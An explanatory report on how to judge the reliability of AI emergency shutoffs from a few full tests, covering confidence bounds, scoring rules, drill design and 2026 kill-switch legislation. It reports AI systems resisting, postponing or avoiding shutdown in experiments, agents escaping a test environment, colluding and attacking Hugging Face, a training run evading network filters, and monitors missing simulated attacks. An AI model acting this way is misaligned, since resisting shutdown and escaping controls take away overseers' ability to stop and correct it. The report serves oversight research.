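# Judging the reliability of an AI safety mechanism from a few full tests

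## Why some AI safety mechanisms can be tested in full only a few times

An AI safety mechanism keeps an AI system from doing harm, or stops the harm once it has begun. Some mechanisms are programs that run alongside a model and check its output. Others are more like emergency procedures, in which people, software and equipment together take a model out of service. One example is the emergency shutoff, which legislators and newspapers usually call a kill switch.

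Suppose a developer of large AI models tells a regulator that its emergency shutoff works, and its evidence is that the shutoff stopped the models in time in all five drills. These results make it hard to believe that the shutoff almost never works, but on their own they cannot rule out, at the customary 95% confidence level, a failure rate as high as 45%. To claim greater reliability, the developer needs other evidence, and the regulator has to decide how much weight to give it.

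The obvious remedy is to run more drills. For some mechanisms that is easy, and for a shutoff it mostly is not.

### Cheap trials and scarce ones

An output filter is a program that scans each of a model's responses and blocks the harmful ones. An engineer can run 10,000 harmful test cases through it overnight, count the misses, change the filter and test it again the next night. If the filter misses 40 of the 10,000, its miss rate on cases of that kind is about 0.4%, plus or minus a little over 0.1 percentage points. The rate in actual use may differ, because the test cases may not resemble what users will do.

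A developer might manage only a handful of full tests a year for mechanisms such as a fleet-wide shutdown (stopping every running copy of a model at once), cutting a whole data centre off from the network, or recalling a model that customers already run on their own machines.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to be able to suspend one account, cut off all users, stop a model from producing outputs and shut the system down altogether. A company that suspends abusive accounts every week gets evidence about the first capability from its ordinary business, but none about a total shutdown.

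The most obvious reason is disruption. A full test of a fleet-wide shutoff has to stop the fleet, so everyone who depends on the model loses access during the test. The bill directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would write the detailed rules, to consider the risk that a shutdown measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether dependent services should move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Unless those backups work, a full test carries the same risk as a real shutdown. A test may also damage the developer's systems. Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, reports that engineers worry about corrupted data and leftover processes when power or connectivity is cut abruptly. Mills names no engineers and gives no measurements, so this is only a plausible concern.

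Full tests would lose a developer only a small share of its annual sales. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $57,000 an hour. A company a hundred times larger earns about $5.7 million an hour. For either company, twenty one-hour tests would take up less than a quarter of one percent of the year. Other effects are harder to price and are probably what deters developers. Customers' own services go down, training runs lose work, and staff spend days preparing a test and then bringing thousands of machines back online.

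A full test may also need several organisations to act together. Developers often run their models on cloud companies' computers, so their own staff cannot always complete a shutdown alone. A government order involves even more parties. Under the House bill, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes it, Homeland Security would issue an order rather than press a button in a government building. It would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then carry out the order, notify affected users where practicable and report back. Organisers of a full test would need every party to play its real part, from the triggering event to the confirmed stop. They would have to find a date that suited all the parties while keeping it from the people whose reactions they were testing.

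The design also changes over time. A developer replaces its models several times a year, and it changes the software that distributes work across its machines more often than that. Any change to the mechanism, or to the AI system it acts on, is an *upgrade*, and after each upgrade, earlier drills may no longer be evidence about how the current shutoff will perform. Five drills spread over a year may be one drill each of five somewhat different systems.

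Some of the situations that matter most are dangerous to stage. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, recounts how OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment that summer through a previously unknown vulnerability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and operated unchecked on the internet for four days. By that account, most of the delay presumably came before anyone ordered a stop. A drill that starts with a scheduled alarm doesn't test the response during that period. Testing it would require a model that really was acting against its controls, and no sensible developer would release one to find out how the shutoff performs.

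### What lawmakers have asked for

Such incidents made the reliability of shutoffs a legislative question in 2026. On 23 July, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a duty to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems.

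The bill does not set a reliability figure or a number of tests, and it does not require testing. It leaves the details to rules that the Secretary of Homeland Security would make through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and to voluntary standards that the agency would publish within 180 days. Those rules could specify a failure rate or a schedule of drills, but the bill does not require them to.

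The bill requires verification only after the Secretary has ordered a company to act and the company has confirmed that it did so. The Secretary must then check the claim by audit, telemetry (the operating data that the system sends back), on-site inspection or other forensic review. The government therefore does not have to check whether a shutoff works until a real emergency. The bill also sets no time limit in minutes or hours. The company must preserve its records, notify users and confirm the action "as soon as practicable". Another clause exempts a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair, but it gives the company no particular reason to look for defects.

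A different House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's training, internal use or deployment, though it does not explicitly require anyone to build the means of doing so.

California has gone further towards asking for evidence in advance. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived the idea. The order told state officials to convene experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November, but did not itself require any company to install a shutoff.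 According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), one of the proposals was a kill switch whose efficacy would be verified "on an ongoing basis" by an independent verification organisation, an outside body that assesses AI systems for safety.

Jason Goldman, a technology executive on the expert panel, counts "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

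The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, and Newsom presented it two days later. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, one of the report's recommendations is to require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown. Al Bayan's Arabic-language article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* gives the fullest description of the testing. Developers and their cloud providers would together prepare shutdown protocols covering training runs, autonomous agents and user access. Independent technical bodies would test the protocols periodically, partly to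 make sure that a model cannot resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to Al Bayan, the report describes models already running on independent outside servers as hard to disable, and a total shutdown as a last resort.

The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and the state currently has no authority to order such a shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December 2026, when they return to Sacramento.

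The published accounts of California's plan use the words "demonstrate" and "periodically" without giving a percentage or a number of tests for either. It may be sensible for a statute to leave these numbers to specialists, but until someone sets them, a shutoff that works nine times in ten and one that works 999 times in a thousand can both pass for a shutdown capability, and an outside body that has watched five successful drills has no agreed way to tell which one it saw.

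### The terms

Engineers who assess emergency systems in other industries have a settled vocabulary for this problem, and statisticians have supplied the rest.

A *demand* is an occasion when the mechanism has to act. If a monitoring team finds a model copying files out of the company's network, and company policy is to stop the model, that is one demand on the shutoff, while a month in which the shutoff is never needed has no demands.

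The *probability of failure on demand*, or *pfd*, is the chance that the mechanism fails on a demand drawn at random from those it will face. A shutoff with a pfd of 0.02 fails, on average, on two of every hundred demands. The risk also depends on how often demands arise, which the pfd does not measure. A pfd of 0.02 means an average of one failure every five years if there are ten demands a year, but one every five hundred years if there is one demand a decade.

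A mechanism's probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on its *demand profile*, which is the mix of situations in which real demands will arise, with their relative frequencies. Suppose nine in ten demands on a shutoff come during working hours, when it fails 1% of the time, and the rest come at night, when it fails 20% of the time because the person who must approve the shutdown is asleep. The pfd is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 2.9%. Drills held only during working hours would estimate the 1% daytime rate instead, however many were run.

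A *full test*, also called an end-to-end test, is a trial of the whole mechanism, from the triggering event to the confirmed safe state. To test a shutoff mechanism, for example, the developer plants a realistic sign of trouble in its monitoring system, the people on duty respond as they normally would, and the test ends when someone has checked that no copy of the model is still running. A *component test* tries one stage on its own. For example, an engineer sends the stop command to a small group of spare machines and checks that each of them received it. Component tests are easy enough to repeat many times, but they cannot reveal an *interface failure*, which arises only when the stages work together. If the alarm identifies a model by its product name but the command system recognises only internal code names, the shutoff fails even though each stage passes its own tests.

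An *upper confidence bound* is a ceiling on the pfd, calculated from test results by a method that gives a true ceiling in a stated share of repeated uses. Suppose the output filter blocks all of 3,000 harmful test cases drawn at random from the kind it will face. The 95% upper bound on its pfd is then about 0.1%, because a filter with a pfd of exactly 0.1% would get through 3,000 cases without a miss only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), and a worse filter would do so even less often. The 95% is how often the method gives a true ceiling, not the probability that this particular filter has a pfd below 0.1%.

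To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown pfd that expresses what there was reason to believe before the tests. The *posterior* is that distribution updated with the test results. For example, an assessor might think a shutoff is equally likely to be sound, with a pfd of 1%, or flawed, with a pfd of 50%. The shutoff then passes one full test. A sound shutoff had a 99% chance of passing and a flawed one a 50% chance, so the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.25), or about 66%. If the assessor had started at 90%, the 90% would have risen to about 95%. With so few tests, the posterior depends heavily on the prior, which is why people argue about the prior.

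### The example shutoff

The calculations from here on use an invented mechanism, the *example shutoff*, which has five stages. All its figures are made up.

| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring software or a member of staff notices the triggering event and raises the alarm |
| Authorise | A person with the authority to do so orders the shutdown |
| Send the command | The order reaches every group of machines that runs the model |
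| Cut compute and network | The machines stop running the model and lose their outside connections |
| Confirm | Staff establish that no copy of the model is still running |

The limit is 60 minutes from the triggering event to the confirmed stop. A shutoff that takes longer has failed, even if every machine eventually stops.

The developer has run five full tests, and the shutoff passed them all, in 31, 35, 38, 42 and 44 minutes. The average is 38 minutes, and the slowest test finished with 16 minutes to spare. The developer has also run sixty component tests of each stage, three hundred in all, with no failures.

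## Stating the claim and designing full tests that count

The example shutoff passed all five full tests. The strength of this evidence depends on decisions the developer should have made before the first test, beginning with the wording of the claim.

### Writing a claim that a test can contradict

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which stops an AI *agent* (a model joined to software that lets it use files, accounts and other programs) by blocking the credentials the agent needs. "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it," the company says in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It is hard to think of a drill that would contradict this claim, because the claim gives no time limit and does not specify what must stop. If an agent's last payment went out four minutes after the order, MuleSoft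 could argue that the order held and a customer could argue that it did not.

The developer of the example shutoff could write its claim like this:

> When a model running in our data centres takes an action on our list of prohibited actions, the shutoff will stop every copy of that model, close its outside connections and cancel its pending instructions to other systems. Within 60 minutes of the action, staff will confirm this from records the model cannot alter. The claim covers the listed versions of the shutoff, the models and the supporting software, and demands that arise in the listed proportions. For these demands, the pfd is no higher than the stated figure.

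The *triggering event* starts the clock, so a convenient choice of event can make a slow response look fast. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a 'kill switch'*. If the clock had started at the discovery, a shutoff could have met a 60-minute limit without preventing anything, because the attack had died down a week earlier.

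OpenAI's current rule for its most severe alerts starts the clock at this later point, when responders are paged. They must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible instruction to staff, but it limits only the time they take to decide. In the example shutoff, it would allow half the hour to pass before anyone sent a command, in addition to the time before the page.

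A full test should therefore begin before the alarm goes off, because a drill that starts with the alarm already ringing will miss any failure in detection. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring in ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the exercise, so the monitoring may do much better on ordinary trouble. Still, detection may well be the weakest stage of a shutoff, and it is the easiest one to leave out of a drill.

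The *safe state* needs as much care as the trigger. An opinion article in Gulf News describes an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and operators who see a quiet dashboard may think the problem is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions. The article cites August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines that run their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes. A provider's control over its own service also doesn't extend to copies that other people run, so a claim should specify which copies it covers.

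Somebody then has to confirm the safe state from evidence that the model could not have changed. METR found small-scale misleading passages in roughly 7% of the ag
transcripts it evaluated. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, recommends using records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register the effects. In its hypothetical logistics system, the main interface acknowledges an order to stop while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service, so an observer who watched only the interface would score the test as a pass.

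The right *time limit* depends on the mechanism. Eurasia Review ties it to the time available before unacceptable harm, and argues that the measured time should include detection, decision, delivery and confirmation. It also warns against averages, which can hide an occasional delay that misses the deadline. The 60-minute limit on the example shutoff therefore applies to every test, so a stop that takes 90 minutes fails even if four others take 20 minutes each.

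The *version* is a list that should include more than the shutoff's own software, because a new model, an added tool, a wider permission or a change in how agents delegate work can each alter what the shutoff has to stop. Unless the list exists before testing begins, a developer can always dismiss a bad result by pointing to something that has changed since the test.

### Scoring the result

Most full tests of a complicated mechanism don't end in a clear pass or failure. For example, a command may fail and then work on the second attempt, or an engineer who happens to be in the building may spot a problem and fix it. If the developer decides how to classify such a test afterwards, it will tend to decide in its own favour, often in good faith. The rules below would suit the example shutoff. Another developer might reasonably choose different rules, provided it chose them in advance.

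| What happened | Score |
|---|---|
| Staff confirmed the safe state within 60 minutes by the written procedure | Pass |
| The first command failed, and a retry that is part of the procedure worked within 60 minutes | Pass, with the retry on record |
| The stop came in time only because of a person or a fix outside the procedure | Failure |
| All machines stopped in time, but confirmation came after 60 minutes | Failure |
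| The records cannot establish when the last copy stopped | Failure |
| Organisers cancelled before the triggering event | No test |
| Organisers called the test off after the triggering event | Failure, unless an outside observer, without knowing how the test was going, finds that the cause had nothing to do with the shutoff |

The rule on unplanned help is harsh, because people do improvise in real emergencies and sometimes succeed. But an engineer who stepped in to make a drill succeed may be on holiday during a real emergency. If the developer wants credit for that engineer's help, it can add the role to the procedure and the duty roster, then test the revised procedure.

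Missing records count as a failure because the developer is making the claim. Eurasia Review treats missing evidence as a separate condition, in which control is "unverified", and puts the burden on the organisation to show that it still has control. The effect on a reliability figure is the same, since an unverified stop can't support a claim of confirmed stops.

Calling off a test is the easiest way to leave a failure out of the record. Suppose the developer had begun six tests but abandoned one after 50 minutes because the command was spreading slowly. If the developer leaves that test out, the record is five passes in five tests, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the pfd is 45%. Counting it as a failure makes the record one failure in six and raises the bound to 58%. Missile-defence programmes also have to decide which tests to count.

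According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, a research model in training at OpenAI got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic kill switch then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Under a 60-minute limit, this is a failure whether the claim covers the automatic stop alone or the response as a whole. If the engineers had stopped the run in 30 minutes, the score would depend on the claim. The automatic stop would still have failed, but the response as a whole would have passed if the written procedure told staff to stop a run by hand when the automatic stop failed.

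Scoring rules also affect the results of much larger studies. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents stop when told to. The researchers cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what the model did next. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature showing that the request came from its authorised operator. The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typed commands) and SWE-chat (recorded conversations between software developers and AI agents). Testing seven models with six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points gave 63,000 trials.

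They counted a reply as non-compliant if the agent postponed, refused or tried to keep working. They did not count an empty or garbled reply as non-compliant, but they kept it in the total. On Terminal-Bench they left out 2.36% of the saved replies because of a particular formatting error, and the share differed between models. They also repeated any request that hit a transmission error and ignored the failed attempt.

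These are reasonable choices for a study of whether models are willing to stop, and Biyani and colleagues explain them in full. Someone judging an emergency shutoff would need nearly the opposite rules. If the order is lost on the way, or the agent answers with gibberish and keeps its access, the shutoff has failed, however willing the agent was. The non-compliance rate of 3.6% on Terminal-Bench therefore does not mean that agents stopped 96.4% of the time. The rules can also err in the other direction, by counting a willing agent as non-compliant. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies whose reasons the researchers classified, the agent accepted the order but chose the command for postponing.

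### Drawing scenarios at random or picking the hardest

The developer can now choose which five situations to stage, either by drawing them at random from the demand profile or by picking the ones most likely to defeat the shutoff.

If a test scenario is drawn at random from the demand profile, the chance that the shutoff fails the test is, by definition, the pfd. A shutoff with a pfd of 45% would pass five such tests only about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), provided that one result does not influence another. This is where the 45% ceiling comes from. If the developer chose the scenarios in any other way, the same arithmetic does not give a ceiling on the pfd.

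A tester with many results can correct afterwards for having tested the wrong mix of situations. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image recogniser that identifies cats correctly 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives 94% accuracy, and reversing the numbers gives 86%. Either tester can weight the two results by the actual ratio of the animals in Germany, which Wiesbrock puts at about three dogs to four cats, and get the true accuracy of 90.7%. Five full tests are too few to estimate a separate failure rate for each kind of situation, so the developer has to get the proportions right when drawing the scenarios.

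To make the draw, the developer lists the kinds of situation in which it might need the shutoff, gives each a share of the total, and uses random numbers to choose the five tests, including the day and hour of each. Someone outside the response team should hold the result. The developer has to judge how finely to divide the list. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until all the cases of each kind are about equally likely to fail, though he admits that nobody can do this fully in practice.

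The shares are the weak point, because a developer that has never had to shut down its whole fleet has no record of when such demands arise and must work from its alarm logs, other companies' incidents and guesswork. Wiesbrock reports from his own experiments that even a rough statistical model gives better results than choosing tests to cover combinations of features. But he studied image recognition, where a tester can count how often each kind of object appears. The profile for a shutoff is closer to an assumption, and the developer should publish it with the claim so that others can dispute it.

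The 45% ceiling already allows for conditions that five random drills happen to miss. If one demand in ten comes at night, there is a 59% chance that the drills include no night drill (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). But a shutoff that always failed at night and never by day would have a pfd of 10%, well below the ceiling. Regulators may still find a random draw unsatisfying, because it seems careless to certify a shutoff that nobody has tried in the dark. The main problem is that a 45% ceiling is weak, and choosing the scenarios differently would not fix that.

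Testing the hardest case removes the need to guess how often each kind of demand arises. Suppose the developer knows that the shutoff is at least as likely to fail in one situation as in any other. Its failure rate in that situation is then at least as high as the pfd. Five passes there put a 95% ceiling of 45% on that failure rate, which is no better than before, but the same ceiling applies to the pfd whatever the demand profile turns out to be.

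It depends instead on the ranking, and such rankings are fragile. It is fairly safe to assume that stopping 10,000 machines takes at least as long as stopping 1,000 with the same software. But the shutoff as a whole may have no hardest case. At three in the morning, the person who authorises a shutdown is hard to reach, but there may be little work running and the machines may stop quickly. At midday she is easy to reach, but the machines are busy and may take longer to stop.

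Biyani and colleagues found the same problem with the models themselves. On SWE-bench, agents most often failed to comply when the request cited a nearly exhausted computing budget. On Terminal-Bench, they failed most often on requests citing a scheduled shutdown or a production emergency, and on SWE-chat, on a plain instruction to stop. The three sources used different interfaces and scoring rules, which could explain some of the variation. But the ranking also changed from model to model within SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain instructions, while the average across all seven models was only 2.7%, so the other six must have complied almost every time. Kimi K3 failed most often on production emergencies, at 7.4%. The developer would have to identify the hardest case again for each new model.

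Non-compliance didn't vary consistently with the timing of the interruption either. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end. Cancelling the task did produce the least resistance in all three sources. This supports the claim that cancellation is the easiest case, but it helps little in finding the hardest.

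With five tests, the developer has to choose how many scenarios to draw at random and how many hard ones to pick. If it draws three at random and picks two hard ones, and the shutoff passes them all, the random tests alone give an upper bound of 63% on the pfd. The hard ones give an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate in hard cases. The combined result of all five describes neither the demand profile nor the hardest case. A failure would also be difficult to interpret, because if the situation that caused it accounts for one demand in a hundred, the pfd might still be as low as 1%.

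It is usually better to stage the hard cases early, while the engineers are still looking for faults and can learn from a failure, and to choose the cases for full tests of the finished version at random. A developer that cannot do both should decide which claim it wants to make and label its drills accordingly.

### Where a drill differs from an emergency

Even a randomly drawn test is staged. Most differences between a drill and an emergency make the shutoff look more reliable than it is, and most of them leave traces that an assessor can look for.

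People who know a drill is coming stay near their desks, so they respond faster. On 20 September, a person at OpenAI acknowledged a real, unexpected alert in three minutes. A developer has many such response times on file from ordinary alarms and can compare them with the times from its drills. If staff answer a drill in 20 seconds but a real page in nine minutes, the drill has left out most of the delay.

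Some exercises consist of discussion and do not operate the safety mechanism. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson describing preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Such discussions can usefully show that nobody knows who may authorise a shutdown, but they are not full tests, and a pass should not be counted as one.

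**An idle system.** Developers prefer to hold drills in quiet hours, when the machines have less to stop and the network carries less traffic that could delay the command. The load recorded during each test shows whether this happened, and Eurasia Review recommends that program offices report the workload and configuration behind every result. If all five drills took place at a fifth of normal load, they were not a random draw from the demand profile, regardless of which test times were randomly selected.

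Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a *stand-down drill* for organisations that want to use AI agents, especially in national security and critical infrastructure. The organisation tells the agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The drill must test the agents while they work together as a team, rather than one agent alone, and the organisation should give agents no access to its systems until it is sure they will obey.

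METR's findings are the best argument for running the shutdown drill on the whole team of agents. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in its July tests from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to inform the others. METR did not examine how to stop such a group, so its report is only indirect evidence about shutdown, but stopping one agent might leave the others working. An assessor can compare the number of agents in the drill, and how much they communicate, with the levels on an ordinary working day.

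The stand-down drill begins with the order to stop, so it covers the last three stages of the example shutoff and omits detection and authorisation. It is a demanding test of those three stages, but not a full test as defined here.

The model in a drill usually has no reason to resist. How much this matters depends on the mechanism. A shutoff that asks the model to stop works only if the model complies, whereas one that cuts the power and the network depends on the model's cooperation only to the extent that the model can interfere.

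The current evidence is fairly encouraging for mechanisms that rely on asking the agent to comply. Biyani and colleagues measured non-compliance across the seven models at 0.8% on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three, while Qwen reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. In 60.8% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, the agent carried on after checking the signature and finding it valid. In one such case, Kimi K3 postponed a shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

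The results were much worse when the agents could not check who was asking. Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0.0% to 23.0%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Without the signature, the models also differed in how readily they obeyed requests from anyone but the operator. The researchers planted 32 such requests in files and data that the agents were reading, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 and Qwen for none. A low pfd does not protect against false stops, so the developer needs a separate claim about those. A drill should also use whatever means of proving authority the operator would have in a real emergency.

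Earlier experiments also suggest that results are sensitive to wording. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded) avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that one study of one task cannot support broad claims that AI systems resist shutdown. Similarly, five drills in which a model obeyed one carefully worded order cannot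 support a broad claim that it will allow shutdown.

None of these experiments tested a determined opponent. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant in their tests. Their agents were also pursuing tasks that the researchers had given them, and an agent that had acquired harmful goals of its own in training might resist more. The researchers blocked the agents' commands and recorded only what each agent chose to do, so a reply that accepts shutdown does not prove that any process stopped. The 63,000 trials are therefore component tests of one part that a shutoff might include.

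A model might behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues could not observe this directly, so they asked two other models to read the transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from an evaluation. Transcripts with a shutdown exchange scored 0.948 on average for SWE-bench, 0.975 for Terminal-Bench, and 0.788 for SWE-chat, which uses real developers' conversations. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.430 before the request to stop appeared, so the request itself made them look much more like tests. Requests that came late in a conversation were less conspicuous than early ones.

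The judges gave genuine transcripts from everyday use an average score of 0.807, so they were evidently too ready to suspect an evaluation. The SWE-chat tests scored 0.788, which means they looked about as natural to the judges as real use. This is encouraging for anyone who builds drills from recordings of actual work, but it does not show whether the tested models noticed the test, or whether noticing would have changed what they did. To find out, researchers would need to give the same model the same order in settings that are more and less recognisable as tests, with everything else held constant. The three sources differ in too many other ways to serve as that comparison.

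A model's recognition that it is being tested leaves less evidence than any other difference between a test and a real demand, so an assessor should treat a record with no sign of it as only weak evidence that it didn't happen. The safest remedy is a shutoff that works without the model's cooperation. If the shutoff does need that cooperation, five passes support a claim only about a cooperative model, and the developer should state that limit in the demand profile.

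### Counting real incidents

Real incidents avoid most of these problems because nobody stages them and they occur in their true proportions, so nobody has to guess the profile. If a developer could count every real demand on its shutoff, it would have better evidence than any drill could give.

An incident should count as a trial only if it met the claim's written definition of a triggering event, involved a listed version, and left good enough records to time the response. The failure of 20 September concerned a training run, so it would not count for or against a claim about models already serving customers, even at the same company. The developer should apply the rule to every incident, preferably through someone who does not yet know how each one ended, so that it doesn't find plausible reasons to exclude the failures.

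When the clock starts also matters here. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation. According to Eurasia Review, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting the transfers. That response would pass if the claim measured time from detection. The example shutoff is timed from the prohibited action, so an assessor would first have to learn how long the activity had gone unnoticed.

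If the claim covers everything from the triggering event onward, a demand that nobody notices counts as a failure, but it never reaches the log. Suppose 20 demands arise in a year. The monitoring misses four, and the shutoff stops 15 of the other 16 in time. The developer's log shows one failure in 16, or about 6%, while the true rate is five in 20, or 25%. News coverage has the opposite bias. Newspapers may report only the one spectacular failure, and a reader who counted news stories would conclude that the shutoff never works.

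OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving the companies' models, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Axios. These include failed attempts and events during deliberate stress tests, and many probably never called for a shutdown. Even a small fraction would outnumber the full tests in any plausible programme. To use the incidents as evidence, a developer would have to apply one fixed rule to all of them and publish how many it rejected and why. It would also need to search old activity records for events that called for a shutdown but that its monitoring had missed.

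## What a few full tests show by themselves

Suppose the developer of the example shutoff avoided all these problems, so its five passes do give a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the pfd. The calculation behind this bound also gives the number of tests needed to support a stronger claim.

### The bound for a clean record

If the pfd is p, the shutoff passes one randomly drawn test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound at confidence c is the value of p at which the probability of a clean record has fallen to 1 − c:

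(1 − p)^n = 1 − c, which gives p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

With five passes and 95% confidence, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45.1%.

| Full tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the pfd | Rule of three (3/n) | Chance that a shutoff with a pfd of 20% passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 1% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 2 in a million |
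| 299 | 1% | 1% | practically zero |

The *rule of three* is a shortcut that doctors use when a treatment has caused no complications so far. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who urged colleagues in the 1990s to report an upper bound in such cases. The shortcut works well for about 20 or more tests, but for five it gives an upper bound of 60%, so an assessor with only a few tests should use the full formula.

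AI researchers have begun to report results this way. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a procedure for evaluating AI systems, reports no false signals in a check of 20 independent components. It gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate, which is within the 20% tolerance set in advance. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gave no false signals in 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper rightly treats this second figure as descriptive only, because several results from one component may not be independent. The same caution would apply if the developer of the shutoff stopped four groups of machines in each of five drills and counted 20 passes.

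A developer also needs to choose the confidence level before testing. The same five passes give a bound of 28% at 80% confidence, 37% at 90% and 60% at 99%, so a developer that chose the level afterwards could largely choose its result.

### What five passes can tell apart

The last column of the table gives the chance that a shutoff passes all five tests. That chance is 33% for a shutoff that fails one time in five, 59% for one that fails one time in ten, and 95% for one that fails one time in a hundred. An observer who sees five passes can't easily tell which of the three was tested.

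*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures evidence by comparing how probable a result is under two hypotheses. A red-team evaluation tries to provoke a model into harmful output. Suppose 520 attempts produce no harmful output. That result is only slightly less likely if the model's harm rate is 0.1% than if it is 0.05%, so it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. A clean record of a fixed size can show less when the harm is rarer.

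By the same comparison, the five passes are strong evidence against a badly broken shutoff, because a shutoff with a pfd of 1% is about 30 times more likely to pass all five drills than one with a pfd of 50%. But the five passes cut the odds that the pfd is 2% rather than 1% by only 5%, while one failure in the five would have nearly doubled those odds. Kaur finds that, in general, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean record when failures are rare under both hypotheses, but a clean record can be stronger evidence when failures are common under the worse hypothesis.

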